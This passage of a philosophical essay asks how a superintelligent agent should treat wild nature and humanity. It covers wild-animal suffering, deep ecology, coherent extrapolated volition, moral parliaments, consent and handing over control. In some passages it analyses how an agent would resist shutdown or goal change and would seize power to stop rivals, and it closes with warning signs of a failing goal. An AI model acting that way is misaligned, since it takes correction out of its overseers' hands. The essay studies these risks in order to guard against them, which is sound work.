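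Elliot thought that part of a wild place's value comes from its unbroken connection with processes that nobody designed. His argument depends on a place's origins, so it applies to restored sand dunes even if it seems odd to call them forgeries when dunes have no artist, and even if the company puts up an honest sign and deceives nobody. He didn't deny that restored dunes are better than a hole in the ground.

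A more serious difficulty is that very few places have such a pure history. Aboriginal Australians managed much of the continent with fire for tens of thousands of years, and sheep keep the hills of the Lake District bare. Wildness seems to come in degrees, and it can return. In 1995 biologists released wolves in Yellowstone National Park, about seventy years after people exterminated them there. Humans planned the release, but the wolves chose where to den and which elk to chase. Elliot's objection becomes weaker the longer a restored place goes unmanaged, but the agent in the absorption case never stops managing it.

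A further problem with the simulated nature in the upload case is whether its animals can feel. If they can, every hunt causes suffering, which the agent has created partly as scenery. If they can't, the uploads are living among realistic images of animals. The agent might design deer that enjoy grazing but are never afraid, though an animal with no fear of wolves would hardly be a deer. It could also let a simulated world evolve without interference for a million years, which would give that world a real history of its own but also a million years of hunts, and the wolves and deer that used to live on Earth would be dead in this case as in the others.

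### The suffering already there

Wild deer feel fear and starve in hard winters, so some people conclude that remaking the natural world could benefit the animals in it. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that he couldn't persuade himself that a kind and all-powerful God would have created wasps whose young feed inside living caterpillars. In *On green*, Carlsmith gives the example of ants that raid other species' colonies, eat some of the pupae, and raise the rest as workers in their own nest.

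The number of animals that die young is more troubling than the examples. A large female cod can lay several million eggs in a season. In a stable population, only about two of all her young live to breed. The others die early, and most of those that hatch starve or get eaten. If very young fish can suffer, the typical cod's life is a few bad days. Many other species reproduce in a similar way.

Shiller uses the suffering of wild animals to support the stronger version of his thesis, in which all animal life on Earth would end along with humanity. In a footnote, he calls their lives "desperate and uncertain" and says it would be better if beings with the best possible lives replaced them, though he accepts that any duty to intervene in nature is controversial. Ines objects to extinction only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. If she also cares about animals, she might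 find his proposal attractive, because a painless end to wild nature would prevent more early deaths than any other policy.

Nobody knows whether suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a mathematical model which implied that it does. In 2019 he and Zach Groff reported an error in the model and found that the corrected version leaves the question open. Much also depends on whether newly hatched animals, such as day-old cod, feel anything, and scientists can't yet tell. Adult animals struggle hard to stay alive, but this doesn't show that their lives are worth living, because evolution would favour that struggle however miserable they were.

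Even if the balance is bad, it doesn't follow that the animals should be wiped out. European governments have nearly eliminated rabies in foxes over large areas by scattering vaccine bait, without killing off the foxes. A superintelligence could presumably do much more to help wild animals, such as treating parasites or preventing famines. Replacing all animals with happy machines wouldn't make any animal happier, so that proposal depends on Shiller's Future Beneficence Principle as much as his proposal about humans does.

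Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka object to intervention on different grounds. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they argue that wild animals form something like sovereign communities, which outsiders may help after a disaster but shouldn't take over. Many people would make a similar argument for humans in the stewardship case, even though the agent may well be running human affairs better than humans did. The comparison is imperfect, because hares don't make political choices and might well prefer a world without foxes. Still, it would be odd to insist that people are entitled to live as they choose and then assume that every other animal would be better off under management.

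A common practical objection to remaking nature is that interference backfires. In 1935 officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and poisoned many of the native predators that tried to eat them. Cases like this give humans a strong reason to be careful, but the reason is much weaker for an agent that could predict the effects of its interference.

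### The flea and the crocodile

Arne Naess, the Norwegian philosopher who introduced the term "deep ecology" in 1973, watched through a microscope as a flea jumped off a lemming and into a drop of acid. It took minutes to die. He wrote that he felt for the flea because he saw something of himself in it. Naess thought that as people mature, they identify with more of what is around them, first family and friends and eventually other species and landscapes. He called the result the *ecological self*. Someone who has it doesn't need to be told that she has a duty to protect a river, just as she doesn't need to be told to protect her own hand.

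The absorption case can seem to fulfill this ideal. The agent has joined every brain and ecosystem into a single mind, which has no outside environment to exploit and would harm itself by harming a river. A follower of Naess might even think that humanity had finally matured.

Val Plumwood, who had worked on the last-man argument as Val Routley with her then husband, Richard Routley, thought the ideal itself was mistaken. She objected that an enlarged self is still looking after itself, and that people who regard a river as part of themselves may assume it needs whatever they need. In her view, caring about the river properly means recognising that it is something else, with a course of its own. A crocodile attack she survived in 1985 illustrates this separateness. The animal seized her in Kakadu National Park and rolled her underwater three times before she got away, and she later wrote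 about the shock of discovering that she was food.

Naess could reply that he was describing sympathy, not a merger. He compared his position to walking a narrow ridge, with isolated individuals on one side and an ocean of mystical unity on the other. When he identified with the flea, it remained a flea and controlled its own movements. In the absorption case, the mind has taken over the flea's nervous system and decides when it jumps, which is the kind of unity Naess wanted to avoid. But Plumwood's criticism explains why his middle position is so narrow. If the ideal is to be one with the river, it is hard to say why one shouldn't control it, since people generally control their own hands. Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, also criticised deep ecology severely, though he wanted to improve it.

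Carlsmith has a related worry about love. He thinks that merging fully with someone would lose the pleasure of meeting a person who can surprise you and look back at you, even though people praise love for making two into one. He prefers the philosopher Martin Buber's picture of two beings who stand face to face. The same point applies to meeting animals. A walker who meets a fox at dusk enjoys it partly because she didn't arrange it and the fox has its own purposes. The mind in the absorption case could never have that experience anywhere on Earth, because it would already have known about the fox.

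### A living thermostat

James Lovelock expected machines to keep the Earth alive for their own benefit. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the planet fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings would soon design themselves and think about ten thousand times faster than we do. He thought they might regard us roughly as we regard plants. But they too would be in danger, he thought, if the planet got much hotter than about 50°C, and the Sun is slowly getting brighter. Forests and ocean algae help cool the Earth, so he expected the machines to want to keep them.

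Lovelock's argument that machines would preserve life to keep the Earth cool is hopeful, and it doesn't require them to be kind. But it assumes that they would stay on Earth and find no better way of cooling it. A superintelligence could perhaps put mirrors between the Earth and the Sun, or move its computers into space, where it would have room for as many radiators as it wanted. If it valued the living planet only for cooling, it would have reason to replace it once a more efficient method was available. Even if it kept Gaia for this purpose, it would need algae and trees but have little use for lynxes.

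### Respect for what nobody made

If machines are to keep the lynxes when they no longer need the forest, they must care about wild things in some other way. Carlsmith tries to describe such an attitude, which he calls "green" after one of the five colours in the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. His central example is someone casually cutting down a giant, ancient redwood for timber. He feels that this would be wrong, and the closest word he can find for his attitude to the tree is *respect*. None of the usual explanations matches what he feels. In front of a redwood, he isn't thinking about future vaccines, the pleasure of other visitors, or the animals that shelter in the tree. He doesn't suppose that the redwood is conscious either, and talk of its rights seems strained to him.

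Green also involves a reluctance to rearrange things merely because one can. Carlsmith finds this attitude in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, where the wise wizard Ogion has the power to turn away the rain but lets it fall on him. A sceptic may attribute this to prudence, since even a wizard can't foresee every effect of moving a cloud. As with the cane toads, that reason would weaken as knowledge grew. Carlsmith doubts that green would become obsolete, and part of him suspects that those with the most power need it most.

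Carlsmith admits that green has weaknesses. His own respect favours things that are large, old and impressive, and he isn't sure it would survive careful reflection. It also can't rest on a general principle of following nature, because styrofoam and chainsaws exist and obey nature's laws, so in that sense they are natural too. Green can also be complacent. Carlsmith complains elsewhere that it tends to look for something sacred in the dark side of life, when bad things can simply be bad. Humans made neither smallpox nor redwoods, but few people feel that smallpox deserved the respect we owe a redwood.

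So respect for what we didn't make is plausible as one reason among others, but it can't be a rule against changing anything. The need for a vaccine would easily outweigh it, though a slightly faster calculation of pi would not. This respect also doesn't depend on any doubtful claim about what trees feel. An agent with some of it would hesitate before turning the last wild valley into hardware, even if every human had approved the plan and a simulation of the valley was prettier.

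### Three judges

The table shows how three people might judge the five cases. One cares about human beings and their freedom, one is an ecocentrist, and one cares only about how much animals suffer.

| Case | Human-centred | Ecocentric | Animal suffering only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Terrible | Terrible | Better in the long run, if the killing is quick |
| Replacement | Depends on whether humans must continue | Depends on what the machines do with the wild | Depends on whether the machines help animals |
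| Upload | Good, if people survive it | Terrible | Better, if simulated animals don't suffer |
| Absorption | Terrible | Disputed | Better, if the mind prevents pain |
| Stewardship | A serious loss of freedom | Perhaps the best of the five | Bad, if the agent leaves the wild alone |

The third judge's verdict on the conversion case shows the risk of caring only whether suffering occurs. A judge who does so can see some good in a planet of machinery where nothing feels anything, because nothing there suffers.

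An ecocentrist might favour the stewardship case even though it puts a machine in charge. Humans have cleared forests and overfished the seas while governing themselves. If the agent fenced off half the continents and let them return to wilderness, many species would do better than they have for centuries. A human-centred judge could agree with all of this and still mourn that people no longer decide anything important, including how much land to set aside for wildlife.

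But the agent in that case makes every important decision, possibly including some about wildlife. Routley criticised the old idea that people should be good stewards of the Earth, looking after it as a manager does a farm. He thought that in a crowded world stewardship would end with every natural area in use, whereas some places should be free from substantial human interference. He would presumably have said the same about interference by a machine. If the agent sets the number of lynxes each spring and puts out every fire that lightning starts, wild places have lost their independence just as people have, and the ecocentrist should be nearly as unhappy as the human-centred judge.

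Ecocentrists would disagree with one another about the absorption case. Aldo Leopold, whose *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) inspired much of the movement, judged actions by whether they preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of living things. A mind that controlled every river could preserve all three. Someone who shares Elliot's concern for undesigned processes would answer that a forest, however healthy, is a garden if nothing happens in it unless the mind allows it.

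Suppose the agent instead linked only human brains and left ecosystems untouched. Both kinds of ecocentrist would lose their objection, even though eight billion people would no longer exist as separate persons. Critics have long attacked ecocentrism for this sort of result. The philosopher Tom Regan called Leopold's view "environmental fascism" because it seemed to allow the sacrifice of individuals for the good of the whole. J. Baird Callicott, Leopold's best-known defender, later answered that our duties to the land add to our older duties to one another without cancelling them. An ecocentrist who accepts this can condemn the altered case as firmly as anyone, but only because of what we owe to people.

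## Which goals to give the agent while the question is open

Engineers who could build a superintelligence would have to give it some goal before philosophers had agreed on the value of forests, uploaded minds or happy machines. Their choice might be permanent. An agent with almost any goal will achieve less of that goal if people switch the agent off or change the goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. A goal that lets people revise it therefore has an advantage over one that seems slightly better today but that nobody could change later.

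### Doing what people ask

The simplest proposal is for the agent to do what living people want. If they ask for a malaria vaccine, it develops one, and if they tell it to leave the Amazon alone, it does. Under this proposal, nobody has to settle what humanity is, and people can check whether they got what they asked for.

People often ask for the wrong thing. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A does what he said without helping him. A superintelligence would be granting much larger requests. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that warns him a wish is deadly, then grants it when he tells it to stop arguing.

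Overruling people for their own good is also dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks someone helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because humans are bad at guessing one another's deeper wishes and too fond of meddling. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI.

Requests that are each sensible can be disastrous together. Suppose a thousand trawler captains each ask the agent for a bigger catch. It finds them the fish, and ten years later there are none left, which none of the captains wanted. An agent that instead works out what the captains would agree on if they could see the whole fishery is already pursuing a more ambitious goal than doing what people ask.

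### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's proposal is the *coherent extrapolated volition* of humankind. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes roughly how it would work. The agent predicts what each living person would want if they knew everything it knows, could consider every argument as quickly as it can, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It acts only where most of these improved people would want the same thing. For example, nearly all of them might want not to become paperclips, so the agent would prevent that, but it would not intervene over pizza toppings, because they might never agree about those.

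Yudkowsky names three things that make such predictions less trustworthy. *Spread* is unpredictability. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if you offered one and complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred is a short distance from his wiser self if he agrees as soon as he hears where the diamond is, and a long distance if he can't make any sense of what that self wants.

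Yudkowsky thought the agent should need much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp, the agent shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should perhaps stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. A strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of people could also outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. Later in the same essay, he doubted whether to build these rules into the starting design, because a system that had to compromise on everything might never escape its designers' mistakes. But for a step like turning the biosphere into hardware, it seems right to give objections extra weight.

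The proposal's main attraction is that it allows for moral progress. In Arbital's example, the ancient Greeks would have told a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. The proposal could also stop people from fighting over control of the agent. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree on an experiment to measure it. Anna and Tomás, who disagree about whether machines may inherit the planet, might likewise agree to let the agent work out what everyone would think after hearing all the arguments. They would find it easier to agree before either knew the answer.

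People's extrapolated wishes may, however, turn out to be too chaotic to give an answer. In that case, Yudkowsky wants the young AI to leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut down, rather than guess. An answer that appalled everyone would be worse than none. To guard against that, he considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted future and reply only yes or no. But he expects even a very good future to horrify us in some way, as America in 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. A judge who could only look at the future could easily mistake moral progress for a programming error, or the reverse.

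Arbital discusses the possibility that 90 per cent of people, even after reflection, would happily own conscious artificial slaves. As a safeguard, it suggests giving the project's contributors a veto. The agent would extrapolate their wishes separately and let them accept or reject the result, but not edit it. If they rejected it, the agent would try again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore everyone else's welfare if it had the power to. After a second rejection, it would shut down. The veto would be reassuring if the contributors were decent, but it gives them more say than other people, and Yudkowsky had insisted that programmers deserve no extra votes.

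Better-informed people might also refuse to let any agent run things, however kind. People go to great lengths to control their own lives, and it isn't obvious that learning more would change that. Yudkowsky's design allows for this, since the system is meant to replace itself or shut down if our extrapolated wishes require it. But nobody knows how to build such a system, and even its advocates propose it only for a later superintelligence. Arbital recommends that the first advanced AI carry out limited tasks instead.

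### Well-being and wild places

An agent that promoted well-being impartially would care how life went for a Peruvian farmer, a pig or a conscious machine, whether or not anybody liked them. This is an advantage, because many of the worst moral mistakes in history consisted of leaving someone out of moral concern.

A perfectly impartial agent would be a danger to the people already here. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith points out that utilitarianism is in theory as deadly as the paperclip maximiser his title refers to. Human bodies are an inefficient way of producing pleasure, so a utilitarian agent with enough power would produce more by turning their atoms into *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Long before that, it would have reason to interfere with Jim, who spends his evenings drinking in front of trashy television when he would get more pleasure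 from Mozart. Engineers could add a rule against killing people or taking over their evenings, but the agent's goal would still give it no reason to leave Jim alone.

An agent could instead aim to protect living systems by keeping forests, reefs and soils healthy and preventing extinctions, including ours. The best reason is that nobody can bring back an ancient forest, whereas people can usually build a data centre later. But the agent would need some way to measure success. If it counted species, it could succeed by keeping twenty animals of each kind in cages. If it weighed living matter, it could succeed by covering the continents with fast-growing eucalyptus. If it tried to keep everything as it was on a particular date, it would have to stop evolution.

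An agent that ranked wildlife above everything else might decide that people were the problem. British colonial officials moved the Maasai out of Serengeti National Park in 1959, and the agent could do the same to all of us. Protecting living systems probably works better as a limit on how the agent pursues other goals than as its only goal.

### Boundaries and the people who like paperclips

Carlsmith thinks that arguments about which values should win tend to overlook the rules we already have for living alongside people with different values. He imagines a sect whose members are kind, honest and law-abiding, and who spend their money on making paperclips, which they store in their garages. Most of us would find this odd, but we wouldn't think anyone had the right to seize the paperclips and put the metal to better use. Carlsmith calls desires about what other people do in their own space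 "meddling preferences".

An agent that respected boundaries wouldn't kill, rob or coerce people, and it would stop others from doing so. Otherwise it would let people decide what happens to their own bodies, homes and countries. Carlsmith also wants it to be "nice", which means giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it. He doesn't think it should try to satisfy everyone's preferences equally, because some people are sadists.

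This goal requires less of its designers than the others do, because they needn't list everything that makes a future good. If Yudkowsky is right that leaving out one value could ruin everything, boundaries would limit the damage. An agent that cared nothing for music would still have no right to demolish a concert hall.

But somebody has to decide where the boundaries are. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have a right to their territory and whether a government may tax rich paperclip-lovers to help poor people who prefer staples, but he doesn't claim to have settled either question. He also thinks privacy shouldn't protect someone who tortures conscious software on a home computer, just as it doesn't protect someone who tortures a child at home.

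Rules against invasion don't determine who should get what nobody owns. Suppose the paperclip-lovers became rich by honest work and acquired nearly all the galaxies, while everyone else lived undisturbed in large territories of their own. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their things. It would be more like losing a race to settle empty land. The Earth isn't empty, so rules against invasion apply here much more clearly than to distant galaxies.

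### Norms from strangers

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that the agent may have to consider more than the Earth. He argues that there may be norms based on the preferences of a "cosmic host", which could include advanced civilisations elsewhere, or on agreements its members have made. We might then have both moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that becomes a good cosmic citizen. He compares caring only about the welfare of humans and other earthly creatures to a person selfishly pursuing only their own interests.

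The idea of a cosmic host encourages modesty, and it would be prudent not to annoy powerful neighbours, but we have never encountered any. *What can we say about the cosmic host* asks whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable and points to assumptions that need better support, such as that aliens and artificial minds would come to think alike. An agent told to follow the host's norms would have to guess them, and we could lose the planet if it guessed wrong.

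Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, shows how far apart such guesses can be. He proposes eight principles that a conscious superintelligence might hold, and admits that no empirical evidence supports them. Yet he has high confidence both that it would treat us well, in the hope that its own successors would treat it well, and that it would put its own needs above ours because we are less sentient. A person who had to obey the laws of a country without knowing them would probably start by breaking as little as possible, and that seems the most an agent could responsibly do for the cosmic host.

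### Waiting

The agent could also have the narrower goal of keeping options open until people have had time to think. It would prevent extinction and other outcomes that can't be undone, and leave the rest alone. Ord calls such a period of thinking the "long reflection". Yudkowsky's proposal similarly has the agent wait wherever humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't yet made.

He also gives an example of a one-way step. Suppose the agent started by giving every person a separate world run only on that person's wishes. If this turned out to be a mistake, people would have no shared way to change the rules. Starting with a system in which humanity decides together is safer, because people could still choose separate worlds later. One can test other choices the same way, by asking which option could still lead to the others.

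Waiting does harm, because about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from illnesses that a superintelligence might cure. The agent could cure those illnesses without settling the larger questions, but it isn't always clear which changes are small. A treatment that stopped ageing, for example, would transform families, careers and politics within a generation, and nobody could easily withdraw it.

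The agent would also have to stop anyone who refused to wait. If a company started building a rival, the agent would need enough power to stop it, anywhere in the world, for as long as the reflection lasted. People reflecting under such an agent might also come to share its preferences. Even so, keeping options open seems a better goal for a first agent than any of the grander ones, especially combined with respect for boundaries, because people could correct more of the agent's mistakes.

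People would still have to use the time well. Carlsmith thought in 2025 that the right successor to our civilisation is a wiser civilisation, helped by AI. On that view, humanity would use the time to become wiser rather than to choose what will replace it.

### One star in a hundred billion

Someone who can't decide between two moral views can look for an option that does well on both. Suppose a judge gives half her credence to an impartial view, on which the best outcome uses all the resources of the galaxy, with its roughly hundred billion stars, to support happy minds. She gives the other half to a preservation view, on which losing humanity and wild Earth would be the only loss. She scores three options from 0 to 1 on each view, then averages each option's two scores.

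| Option | Impartial view | Preservation view | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use every star system | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Use none | About 0 | 1 | About 0.5 |
| Use all except the solar system | 0.99999999999 | 1 | 0.999999999995 |

Reserving the solar system scores almost perfectly on both views. It lowers the impartial score by one part in a hundred billion and raises the preservation score from 0 to 1, so it remains the best option as long as her credence in the preservation view is more than about one in a hundred billion.

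The example works only if both views are given the same scale, and a follower of the total view could object to that. Dividing the 10^58 possible lives among the reachable stars gives about 5 × 10^36 lives per star, so the reserve is a good choice only if humanity and wild Earth are worth more than that many happy people. If the stakes on a view can grow without limit, even a tiny credence in it can eventually outweigh everything else the judge believes.

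The judge can reply that nobody knows how to convert losses on one view into losses on the other. That is true, but using equal scales is also a choice. Bostrom has suggested instead imagining a parliament in which delegates for each moral view bargain with one another. Delegates who care intensely about one decision can use most of their influence on it, so those for the preservation view would gladly give up every other star in exchange for ours.

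According to Arbital, the original version of the parliament gave each delegate a chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining failed. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in this. Suppose one delegate in a hundred wants to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the others, the random draw is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than an empty universe. The malicious delegate could demand nearly everything in return for not doing harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start from a random draw. A parliament of moral views therefore needs rules against such threats, and choosing those rules requires a moral judgment.

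The reserve's score of 1 may also be too high, because the preservation view, as the judge stated it, requires only that humanity and wild Earth survive. If she thinks most of what is worth preserving is people's freedom to govern themselves, she might give 0.3 to a reserve where the agent makes every important decision, which would lower its expected score to about 0.65. This is still better than using every star, but a self-governing reserve would score nearly 1. Someone who held the impartial view could also accept a self-governing reserve, but would probably want to forbid its inhabitants from building a rival superintelligence.

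Self-rule has limits in a reserve. India bans outsiders from approaching North Sentinel Island, and the people who live there run their own affairs. But they have no say over the climate, the shipping nearby, or whether India will keep the ban. Humans would be in much the same position if a superintelligence set the solar system aside for them.

The last difficulty is that rivals might not honour the bargain. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that set aside land including the Black Hills for the Lakota and other Sioux. An army expedition found gold there six years later, and Congress took the hills in 1877. The judge has a reason to keep her own bargain because she gives weight to both views, but an agent that gave no weight to the preservation view would lack that reason. The reserve would therefore need a defender. Giving up one star in a hundred billion would hardly weaken that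 defender against its rivals.

### Who could agree

An option can be a fair compromise between moral views even if the people living under it never agreed to it. In practice, the person who decides to start a superintelligence might be the head of a company or a government, afraid that a competitor will do it first.

A worldwide vote would be better, but it couldn't authorise everything. A majority can legitimately set a speed limit, but not force a particular person to have an operation. Scanning people's brains seems more like forcing the operation, while choosing an agent to enforce laws seems more like setting the speed limit, except that voters can change a speed limit later.

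The agent might instead predict that everyone would agree if they knew more. Doctors rely on something like this when they operate on an unconscious patient, but if she is awake, they have to ask her. A buyer who correctly predicts that you would sell your house for a certain price still can't move in until you sell it. Such predictions could help the agent decide what to propose, but it would still have to ask people whether they agree.

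We can't ask future people what they want, so the best we can do for them is probably to leave them real choices, including the choice to dismiss the agent. An agent that had to win a new vote every twenty years would respect future people more than one with a permanent mandate, as long as it didn't control what voters heard.

Other species can show what they want in small matters, as a fox does when it avoids a trap, but they cannot agree to a new planetary government. People can act for them. In 2017 New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, with two guardians, one nominated by the Māori tribes of the river and one by the government. Guardians like these could at least refuse a plan that would plainly destroy what they were guarding.

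Yudkowsky's proposal would extrapolate the wishes of living humans only. Arbital's reasons for leaving out other mammals include that their extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and that they can't withdraw their support from the project. It argues that animals should be safe anyway, because a small group of people who cared strongly about them could outweigh a majority who gained little from hurting them. That may be right, but being unable to protest is usually a reason for others to take more care. Arbital includes young children and uncontacted tribes partly because they will be present in the future, but the lynxes will be present too, if all goes well. Carlsmith thinks that if AIs with moral status already share the world with us when someone makes this choice, they should plausibly have a say too, even if their values are very different from ours.

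Since nobody can agree on behalf of all these beings, it makes sense to require more agreement for steps that are harder to reverse. A town can try letting the agent run its buses for a year if most residents want to, but turning the last forest into hardware would need consent that no one can give.

### Comfort without a say

Many hopeful plans would still leave people with little control over their future. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo recalls someone at a large AI lab telling her that humanity would end up under the permanent rule of an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. This wasn't the outcome he preferred, but he thought it was much better than everyone dying.

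As Teslo understands him, Scott Alexander favours a version in which people first become convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". She asks how anyone could be sure of that, what democracy would mean afterwards, and at what point most of humanity would have agreed. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would still be useful to one another. A few weeks of conversations can't show how common such views are among AI researchers, but her questions would be good even if only a few people held those views.

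A defender of handing over control could answer that most people control very little now. A bus driver in Lagos doesn't decide whether there will be a war, and a benevolent agent could give her better health, more money and more free time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. It adds that control exists at different levels, and that one person or group can have it while another loses it. The driver might therefore gain control over her week while humanity lost control over its direction.

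The words about a foregone conclusion matter because a parliament that always votes for what the agent was going to do anyway gets everything it votes for without controlling anything. Chin and colleagues also think that people in control must be able to change their goals, as voters do when they remove a government.

Yudkowsky tried to leave room for this. He hoped an agent carrying out humanity's wishes would choose a few background rules that people could learn and understand, and wouldn't optimise the details of their lives. He also thought the system would turn into direct voting as people became wise enough for their votes to match what they really wanted. But the agent would judge when they were wise enough. Colonial governments often promised their subjects self-rule when they were ready for it, but seldom judged them ready.

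### Signs that a goal is failing

People living under an agent might notice that its goal was a bad one before the damage was complete. The following signs would be worth watching for:

- The agent takes irreversible steps early, when waiting would cost little. It uploads a million people, for instance, before anyone has found out whether the first ten feel anything.
- People still complain, petition and vote, but nothing changes as a result. Over hundreds of disputes, the agent never once gives way.
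- Important words change their meaning in the agent's favour. A managed park counts as wilderness, or not objecting within an hour counts as consent.
- Those who want to leave an arrangement have nowhere to go, or can't live without the agent's help once they have left.
- People's wishes move steadily towards whatever is easiest for the agent to provide.
- The agent's reasons become impossible to follow just when its actions become impossible to undo.

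None of these signs proves that the goal is bad. The agent might understand a dam better than the town that votes against it, and people's wishes change for innocent reasons too. Early irreversible steps are the most serious sign, because they remove the chance to find out whether the goal is bad. The agent might have a good reason to act quickly if an asteroid were a week away, but not to rush to replace a forest that has stood for ten thousand years.

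Noticing a warning sign is useful only if someone can still stop the agent. Whoever sets its goals could require it to pause before every irreversible step, long enough for people to object. They could also test periodically, before any emergency, whether an objection stops it.
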